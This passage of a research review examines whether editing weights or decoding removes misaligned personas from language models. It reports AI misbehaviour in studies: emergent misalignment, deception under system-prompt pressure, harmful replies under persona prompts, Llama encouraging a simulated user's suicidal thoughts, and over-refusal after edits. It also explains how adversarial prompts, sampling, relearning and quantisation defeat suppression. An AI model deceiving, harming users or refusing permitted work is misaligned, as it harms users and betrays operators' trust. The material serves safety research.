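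Another edit used three published versions of the model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Nadaf took the weight change from each fine-tuning run and subtracted only the part that lay along the persona directions.

| Fine-tuned on | Rise in misalignment margin from fine-tuning | Fall after subtracting the persona part |
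|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 30.1 | 0.03 |
| Financial advice | 30.9 | 0.15 |
| Extreme sports | 30.6 | 0.09 |

The subtraction reversed at most 0.5 percent of the rise, which is about what one would expect, since the persona part made up only about 0.3 percent of each weight change. In two of the three models, the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning had taught fell by more than the broad misalignment did.

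Nadaf's experiment shows that directions found in the activations are a poor guide to which weight changes carry the persona. It is not evidence against negating task vectors, because subtracting the whole weight change from the fine-tuned model would have restored the original assistant exactly.

### Injecting the persona again

Nadaf tested whether a different edit removed the persona or only suppressed it. The edit deleted the persona directions from the output of six matrices in the original assistant, two in each of three layers. Nadaf then injected the persona directly into the activations at increasing doses, without any training. If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the original or responded less to each increase.

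| Model and injected direction | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Dose at which the margin had risen by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited, same persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited, persona direction found again | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited, random direction | 1.1 | not reached |

The persona reappeared at the same dose in both models, and the edited model responded about 21 percent more strongly. Nadaf tried doses only in steps of 0.075, so a small difference in that dose could have gone unnoticed. The stronger response is more informative, because removing the persona would have weakened the response.

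For the third row of the table, Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona again, using the same pairs of prompts. About 97 percent of the new direction lay inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write into the same stream of activations, so the other 90 could still produce the persona's pattern even if the deleted weights stayed deleted. The 97 percent figure measures only where the new direction points, not how strong the pattern is.

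Injection is a demanding test because it puts the persona's pattern directly into the activations, so it would succeed even if an edit had stopped the model from ever producing that pattern itself. A model could fail this test and still be safe against every prompt a user might type. But the edited model could act on the pattern without new training, so the persona had not been removed. The experiment also doesn't show that the edit suppressed the persona, because Nadaf edited an assistant that had never been misaligned and so had little misbehaviour to reduce.

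Nadaf also tested the edited model without injection, using a trigger prompt whose framing was meant to bring the persona back. The paper's accounts of the result conflict. According to the main text, the margin rose past the threshold used in the injection test, but according to the appendix, it rose without reaching that threshold. Neither gives the size of the rise. The trigger therefore seems to have made misaligned answers more likely, but the study doesn't establish that the persona returned. Nadaf cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that after common remedies, misalignment could remain but show only in particular contexts.

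### Blocking the persona during training

Blocking the persona directions in the activations during harmful fine-tuning worked much better than editing the weights afterwards. As mentioned earlier, it reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

The blocking also removed the narrow behaviour in the training data, for which the model's score fell from 90 percent to zero. This is partly because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour, which was itself bad advice, on the same alignment scale, so a model that became well behaved in general would score low on the narrow behaviour too. Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still portray a bad character on request, or whether its general abilities had suffered. The blocking may therefore have prevented misalignment by making the model unable to represent bad characters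 at all.

This drawback may be partly avoidable. Nadaf describes a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt that blocked a persona direction in another Qwen model during fine-tuning on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. But pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training, instead of just blocking the direction, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Drake and Eberstadt think the optimiser compensated for the push. Trying to subtract a persona during training could therefore make it stronger.

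Timing also matters. When Nadaf blocked the directions in a model that was already misaligned, only 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared. By then, either the persona had other ways to affect the output or the blocking was less effective.

The results for the weights differed from those for the activations. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions had almost no effect on the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6 percent with the restriction and 26.7 percent without it. Fine-tuning had changed the weights along other directions. About 17 percent of the weight change in the relevant matrices lay along eight of these, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance.

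Forbidding changes along those eight directions lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. It also lowered the margin for portraying a capable bad character from 9.3 to 3.5. Nadaf did not try deleting these directions from a finished model. All three edits after training used directions taken from the activations, so their failure doesn't rule out that a better-chosen edit could work. The study used only one model, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, and other models may store personas differently.

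### How quickly does forgotten material come back?

Researchers who study unlearning often use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the edited model on a small amount of the forgotten material. If the model then recovers much more than those few examples contain, most of the material was probably still in the weights.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted text less probable than it was in the original model. They also tried adding sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would give about 25.

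| Examples used for relearning | NPO | NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 43 | 30 |
| 40 | 61 | 50 |
| 60 | 63 | 55 |

Before relearning, both models seemed to have forgotten nearly everything, and the test couldn't distinguish them. Training on forty examples brought back much of the knowledge in both, though more slowly with the second method.

Testing with prompts can also miss this difference. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples all failed to restore what a 6-billion-parameter model had unlearned, but fine-tuning did restore it. By the strict definition, that model might count as having lost the knowledge, since only new training brought it back. In practice, a developer also needs to know how much training that takes.

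Unlearned material can sometimes return without further training. Fan, Wang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to lower precision, a common way to save memory. In a model unlearned with NPO, rounding to 4 bits raised the score for remembering forgotten material from books from 2.1 to 30.3. The same rounding had no effect on the hazardous biology questions. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, and rounding can undo small changes. A negated task vector may also consist of small changes, so a developer who compresses a model after subtracting a persona should test it again.

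Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as school maths, also weakened unlearning in Fan, Wang and colleagues' experiments, though generally less than training on the forgotten subject did. A persona could therefore return by accident when someone adapts the model for another purpose.

Relearning tests need controls too. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), on three models relearning undid the most forgetting in the methods that had looked best beforehand. But in one case, unlearning had badly damaged the whole model. Relearning raised its accuracy on general questions from 26 to 55 percent, so some of the apparent return of forgotten knowledge was a recovery of general ability. Comparisons can also mislead when methods start from different levels of forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares two methods at stages where they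 had forgotten almost equally well, so that differences after relearning reflect how durable the forgetting was.

### Relearning a behaviour

Most relearning tests concern knowledge, not personas. Two studies come closer by testing behaviour.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tried to make models forget how to give abusive answers about animals and how to flatter users, as well as several kinds of knowledge. On animal abuse, the other leading methods at first suppressed the behaviour as well as theirs did, but relearning fully reversed the effect. They traced this to the other methods and relearning both concentrating their changes in directions the model also uses for ordinary text. Unlearning in those directions damages general abilities and is easy to undo.

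Their method first trains a temporary adapter to bring out the bad behaviour, then calculates an update against that behaviour and weakens the parts of the update that lie along the most heavily used directions. This resembles negating a task vector from a single training step, with much of the shared part removed. After relearning, the remaining reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the other methods, across behaviour and knowledge. This suggests that the shared parts of personality vectors affect how long a subtraction lasts, as well as its side effects.

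Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied models that normally answer correctly but give a false answer when the system prompt rewards it, for example by telling them to agree with the user. They trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to answer honestly under this pressure. One existing approach trains the models to respond as if the pressure weren't there. It removed nearly all the deception, but the models began to ignore system prompts more generally, including harmless instructions and requests to keep secrets. Neither the deception rate nor standard ability tests detected this damage.

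Tang and Khanna's own method trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning and then answer honestly. It also trains the model to follow harmless system prompts. Deception fell from 50–67 percent to 1–2.5 percent, and the models kept following other instructions. But ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception. The same steps produced much less deception on questions where the original model had resisted the pressure, so the fine-tuning probably mostly restored an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one.

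Simulating the ten-step attack during training enabled the model to withstand it, but the model then made less use of its system prompt. This would be a serious drawback for anyone isolating a persona, because developers often use the system prompt to describe the character they want.

None of these relearning experiments included negation of a task vector, though *SEPS* (2025) uses it as a comparison method for unlearning. The arithmetic gives some reason to expect that negation is easy to reverse. If the weight changes are small, training the negated model on the villain's material again should add back roughly the vector that the developer subtracted. One repetition of the original training would bring the model close to its original weights, and a second would produce the villain.

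A relearning test for a persona would also have to account for how easily an ordinary assistant changes character. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples, and no villain persona had been subtracted from that model beforehand. Turning a negated assistant into a villain with the same number of examples would therefore show very little about whether the subtraction had removed the villain. A more useful test would train the negated assistant and an unedited copy on the same examples and compare them at regular intervals. If both became villainous at about the same rate, the subtraction would have done little more than lower the character's starting probability.

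## Does the suppression hold under adversarial prompting?

Anyone who controls the decoding or the weights can reverse the arithmetic that suppresses a persona. Most users control only the prompt, but this gives them more influence over the persona than it might seem, because every model in the calculation receives the prompt, including the ones meant to correct the output.

### How a prompt can outweigh an offset

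Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, one leading to the unwanted character's answer and the other to a refusal. The log-odds of the unwanted reply are the logarithm of its probability divided by the refusal's probability. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In proxy tuning, Liu and colleagues add an offset to the large model's logits, so the log-odds also add up:

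log-odds in the combination = log-odds in the large model + b × (log-odds in the small tuned model − log-odds in the small base model)

The prompt affects all three terms on the right. This example uses invented log-odds and a contrast strength of b = 1:

| | Large model | Small tuned model | Small base model | Offset | Combination | Chance of the unwanted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −1 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −6 | 0.25% |
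| Adversarial prompt | +4 | 0 | +3 | −3 | +1 | 73% |

The adversarial prompt makes the large model much more likely to give the unwanted reply. It also makes the small tuned model about equally likely to give that reply or not, which shrinks the offset from −5 to −3. The offset still reduces the odds of the unwanted reply by a factor of 20, but that is no longer enough to suppress it.

Raising b to about 3.3 would bring the adversarial prompt's total back to −6 but would also magnify the small model's unnecessary caution. Suppose that on a harmless request the large model's log-odds of refusing are −3 and the offset adds 1. The combined model would then refuse 12 percent of the time at b = 1 and 58 percent at b = 3.3.

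Increasing b can even make the unwanted reply more likely. A base model often doesn't treat a prompt as an instruction, so an adversarial prompt might sway the small tuned model more than the small base model. The offset would then favour the unwanted reply.

Test results also depend on how the software picks tokens, since always taking the most probable token can hide replies that random sampling would sometimes produce. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found that some prompts seem safe only because researchers tested them with one decoding setting. For one model trained specifically to withstand attacks, it found no successful attack prompts under the default setting, but it found some for 2.3 percent of requests when the software sampled from several likely tokens. With random sampling, a user can also repeat a prompt and may get a different reply. If each attempt has a 0.25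 percent chance of producing an unwanted reply, about 280 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one.

### Keeping an assistant to its subject

Dong and colleagues tested system prompt strength, their contrast between a persona prompt and a default prompt, on the OffTopicEval benchmark. The system prompt makes the model a specialist, such as a medical assistant, that should answer questions in its field and refuse all others. The benchmark covers 21 fields, with 50 on-topic and 50 off-topic requests for each. It also includes adversarial versions of off-topic requests, written to trick the model into answering. The table gives percentages at b = 0, 1 and 2.

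| Model | Proper requests accepted | Ordinary off-topic requests refused | Adversarial off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53 → 36 → 25 | 66 → 76 → 86 | 35 → 44 → 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89 → 84 → 75 | 33 → 46 → 59 | 45 → 57 → 67 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90 → 80 → 73 | 52 → 61 → 79 | 18 → 37 → 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 → 73 → 44 | 18 → 61 → 81 | 1 → 15 → 30 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80 → 66 → 61 | 50 → 76 → 77 | 14 → 22 → 30 |

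Contrast made every model refuse more off-topic requests of both kinds, but also more of the proper requests it should have answered. Dong and colleagues, however, write that acceptance stayed stable or even rose. At b = 2, Llama refused 56 percent of proper requests but only 30 percent of adversarial ones. The smallest Qwen model and Olmo also refused proper requests more often than adversarial ones. Only the two larger Qwen models were clearly more selective.

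Llama's figures fit the log-odds argument well. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, raising b from 0 to 2 increased the log-odds of refusal by 3.0 for ordinary off-topic requests and by 3.4 for adversarial ones. The contrast therefore affected the adversarial requests at least as much, but the model refused them much less often at b = 0. The largest increase, 4.7, was for the proper requests. This comparison is rough because the percentages are shares of many different requests, not the chance of refusing any one of them.

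The researchers also replaced the default prompt with an explicit negative prompt, which described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. This table compares b = 0 with b = 3:

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Ordinary off-topic requests refused | Adversarial off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53 → 78 | 66 → 53 | 35.1 → 26.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89 → 94 | 33 → 50 | 44.7 → 34.7 |
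| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90 → 94 | 52 → 67 | 17.7 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 → 96 | 18 → 63 | 1.4 → 4.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80 → 94 | 50 → 55 | 13.5 → 12.7 |

Acceptance of proper requests stayed high or improved, and four of the five models refused ordinary off-topic requests more often. But Llama refused adversarial requests only slightly more often, and the other four models refused them less often. Dong and colleagues write that the advantage of explicit negative prompts is particularly evident on adversarial requests, but their figures contradict this.

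A likely reason is that the adversarial requests look like proper ones. The specialist and the overly helpful assistant would both answer them, so their logits mostly cancel, leaving little push toward refusal. The contrast also makes most of the models more willing to answer proper requests, which would make them more willing to answer disguised ones too. An explicit negative prompt therefore makes the specialist's existing distinctions more precise, but it doesn't help with requests that the specialist misclassifies.

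### Jailbreak tests of safety decoding

An off-topic answer is usually harmless. Researchers have run harder tests, often called jailbreak tests, in which they use adversarial prompts to request dangerous or abusive material.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used a fine-tuned expert to strengthen refusals. They gave a model 36 harmful requests, kept the replies that refused, and trained a LoRA adapter on them to make the expert. For the first two tokens of each reply, the software considers only tokens that rank high under both models and computes

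new score = p + 3 × (p of the expert − p of the original model)

where the plain p is the token's probability under the original model. The rest of the reply comes from the original model alone.

The formula uses probabilities instead of logits, which limits how much an adversarial prompt can change the result through the original model. Suppose the only choices are to comply or to refuse, and the prompt makes the original model certain to comply. If the expert's probability of complying is p, complying scores 3p − 2 and refusing scores 3(1 − p), so complying scores higher only if p is above 5/6. A logit offset has no such limit, because the original model's log-odds can be large enough to outweigh any fixed correction.

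Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack. Against Vicuna-7B, an early chat model with weak safety training, the attacks succeeded 40 to 100 percent of the time without the method and 0 to 9 percent of the time with it. Against Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the highest success rate fell from 32 to 4 percent. The method also lowered scores on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary conversation, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generating text took 3 to 7 percent longer.

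These attack success rates may be too low, because any reply containing a standard refusal phrase counts as a successful defence. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied, which such a count would miss. GPT-4 also rated the replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's averages with the method were between 1.1 and 1.4, so most replies seem to have been harmless. But the replies that began with a refusal and then complied show a weakness in correcting only the first two tokens. An opening refusal makes further refusal more likely, but a strong enough prompt can still get the model to comply.

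SafeDecoding did much worse in a newer test. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two later models against seven kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a safe reply, according to a separate classifier.

| Requests | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With SafeDecoding | Mistral-7B alone | With SafeDecoding |
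|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without an attack | 99.6 | 99.0 | 44.4 | 63.3 |
| Average of seven attacks | 31.0 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 19.3 |

Much of Qwen's disappointing average comes from one attack, which the model resisted 94 percent of the time by itself but only 68 percent with SafeDecoding. Across the other six attacks, average resistance rose from 20 to 27 percent. With SafeDecoding, Mistral failed to reply safely to more than a third of the harmful requests even without an attack, so its expert may have been weak from the start.

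ROSE, which subtracts the scores of the same model prompted to be dishonest, also had uneven results. Dang and colleagues reported an average for each of three models, but results varied even more between individual attacks. On Llama 3.1, ROSE increased resistance to all seven attacks, though the model still gave unsafe replies to about half of the requests written in cipher. On Qwen2.5, resistance fell from 14 to 12 percent for requests in other languages and from 3 percent to zero for an attack called ReNeLLM. On Gemma 2, resistance rose from 27 to 87 percent for ReNeLLM but only from 6 to 7 percent for another attack, AIM. The small declines could be due to chance, but they suggest that ROSE doesn't help for some combinations of model and attack.

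Self-CD, a related method that contrasts prompts, raised average resistance from 38 to 55 percent on Llama 3.1 but lowered it from 41 to 38 percent on Qwen2.5.

Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, even when the model and the attack have the same names. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 47 percent of AutoDAN attack prompts in Dang and colleagues' test but 14 percent in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' test. For the ReNeLLM attack, it resisted 3 percent in Dang and colleagues' test and 20 percent in the other. The two groups probably used different prompts and judges. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, but both groups tested these methods as competitors to their own and had more reason to tune their own carefully.

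With that caveat, methods that monitor or change the model's internal state did much better on the same prompts. Dang and colleagues' method scales down part of the model's internal computation when its attention becomes unusually spread out. It resisted 97, 98 and 89 percent of attacks on the three models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to describe its own unfinished reply as illegal and unethical, and stopped the reply if that likelihood rose too high. After some extra training for the model that did the checking, their method resisted 95 percent of attacks on Qwen and 98 percent on Mistral.

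The second method worked much better when it checked during the reply. Against one attack on Qwen, it resisted 96 percent of prompts when it checked at a random fifth of the tokens, but only 29 percent when it checked just the finished reply. Corrections limited to the first two tokens could also miss harmful text, because they can't respond to anything the model writes later.

None of these experiments included attackers who could study the defence and adapt to it. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. The models were also small. Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the later tests of ROSE and SafeDecoding used models with 7 to 9 billion.

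### Methods without a direct test

Nobody seems to have published a jailbreak test of a model that uses proxy tuning or emulated fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), in which a small safe model guides a larger one. Earlier researchers had combined models' predictions mainly to make text less toxic or more positive, and applying the same arithmetic directly to adversarial prompts did not give a good combination of safety and usefulness. Liu and colleagues tested lists of hateful statements, which strongly evoked an unwanted character but were not written to defeat the offset.

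SafeDecoding's results don't show whether proxy tuning holds up under adversarial prompting, because SafeDecoding's expert starts as a copy of the model it corrects, so the two understand a prompt about equally well. In proxy tuning, the expert may be ten times smaller than the large model. If an adversarial prompt hides a request in a way that only the large model can decipher, nothing triggers a refusal in the small tuned model, and the offset contributes little. But a small model might also refuse because it can't follow a complicated attack. Only an experiment could show which happens more often.

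The available test of negation concerns knowledge rather than a persona. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, compared ways to make Llama-2-7B forget hazardous biology, including subtracting a task vector. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Original model | Task vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 24.2 | 39.7 |
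| Prefilling attacks that succeeded, in two versions | 38.2 and 38.6 | 38.6 and 40.7 |
| AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | 17.8 | 7.6 |
| Refusals on a test of excessive caution | 87.8 | 99.6 |

The subtraction made the model more vulnerable to one attack, less vulnerable to AutoDAN and about equally vulnerable to a third. The model also refused almost everything on the test of excessive caution afterward, which may explain why it resisted AutoDAN better. However, Yan and colleagues found that the subtraction had a negligible effect on the hazardous knowledge itself, so the jailbreak results mostly reflect the side effects of an unsuccessful subtraction. They don't show whether a model would stay in character after a developer had successfully subtracted a villain, and no jailbreak test of such a model seems to exist.

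At least one experiment has directly tested a merged model on adversarial prompts. Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusing model with a grading model, and the result kept most of the refusing model's refusals of adversarial prompts but also refused more harmless ones. The refusing model had been trained on adversarial prompts, though, so a persona vector made from ordinary conversations might offer much less protection.

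### Trait adapters and adversarial prompts

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues tested whether changing an assistant's personality also changes how it responds to attacks. They applied their Big Five adapters to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful adversarial prompts and harmless ones. They measured how often the model complied with the harmful requests and how often it refused the harmless ones.

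No single adapter reduced harmful compliance while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. Amplifying agreeableness lowered harmful compliance but caused extra refusals, and adding conscientiousness prevented most of them. Amplifying conscientiousness alone had a small effect on harmful compliance and almost none on refusals.

A more agreeable assistant complies less with harmful requests. On a separate set of harmful requests, suppressing agreeableness made the model more likely to help. Baines and colleagues' description of agreeableness included trust and compliance, but also altruism and concern for others. That concern may lead an agreeable assistant to refuse when an answer would harm people.

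The combination improved a behaviour more than either adapter did alone, which is encouraging for weight arithmetic. But the adapters were improving the assistant's temperament, not specifically suppressing the other characters that an adversarial prompt might evoke. The test also used prompts from an existing collection, so it doesn't show how well the combination would resist someone trying to defeat it.

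### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the model's activations to see how firmly post-training holds a model to its assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. They recorded the average activations for each role and for the models' ordinary answers, then computed

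assistant axis = average activations of the ordinary assistant − average activations over the other roles

The axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Professional roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant's end, and fantastical ones are near the other. When the researchers pushed two base models toward the assistant's end, the models more often completed self-descriptions as helpful people such as therapists and consultants, which fits the persona selection account.

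Prompts could easily move the models away from it. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigned a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of replies were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the model received only the question. That is an increase of roughly 4 to 7 in log-odds. The adversarial prompt in the earlier example raised the large model's log-odds by 5, so shifts of that size occur in practice.

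Their remedy, activation capping, works differently from adding an offset. At each chosen layer, the software measures how far the activations lie along the axis and raises any value below a threshold t up to that threshold:

new activations = activations − v × min(activations · v − t, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose the threshold is 10. If one prompt pushes the value down to 4 and a stronger one pushes it down to 2, capping raises both to 10 by adding 6 and 8 respectively. A fixed offset of 5 would leave them at 9 and 7. Capping changes nothing when the value is already above 10, which should limit the effect on ordinary conversations.

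Capping reduced harmful replies to the attacks by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Attacks that succeed 65 to 89 percent of the time without capping would still succeed about 26 to 35 percent of the time with it. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same attacks and ability tests, so the protection could be weaker against new prompts.

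The axis measures distance from the assistant, not how harmful a character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. When the model was near the assistant's end of the axis after the first turn, it very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role, and position correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Capping could therefore suppress harmless characters along with harmful ones, which would be a problem for applications that rely on role-play.

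### Drift without an attack

A model can also leave its persona without anyone trying to make it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted toward the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

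The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. So the persona depends heavily on what the user has just written, though that message also reflects the earlier conversation. The persona doesn't seem to wear away steadily as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

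Baines and colleagues' 15-turn test of openness, described earlier, also involved no attack. They chose openness because they guessed it might reflect a model's willingness to role-play, and the unmodified model's openness varied widely. The effect of a system prompt faded, but a weight adapter and activation capping along the assistant axis both kept openness low throughout. The adapter's replies were slightly more coherent than those produced with capping.

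The researchers did not adjust the three methods to equal strength, so the test can't show which one reduces openness most. The effect of contrasting two system prompts might fade over a long conversation, as the effect of the single system prompt did, but neither group measured this.
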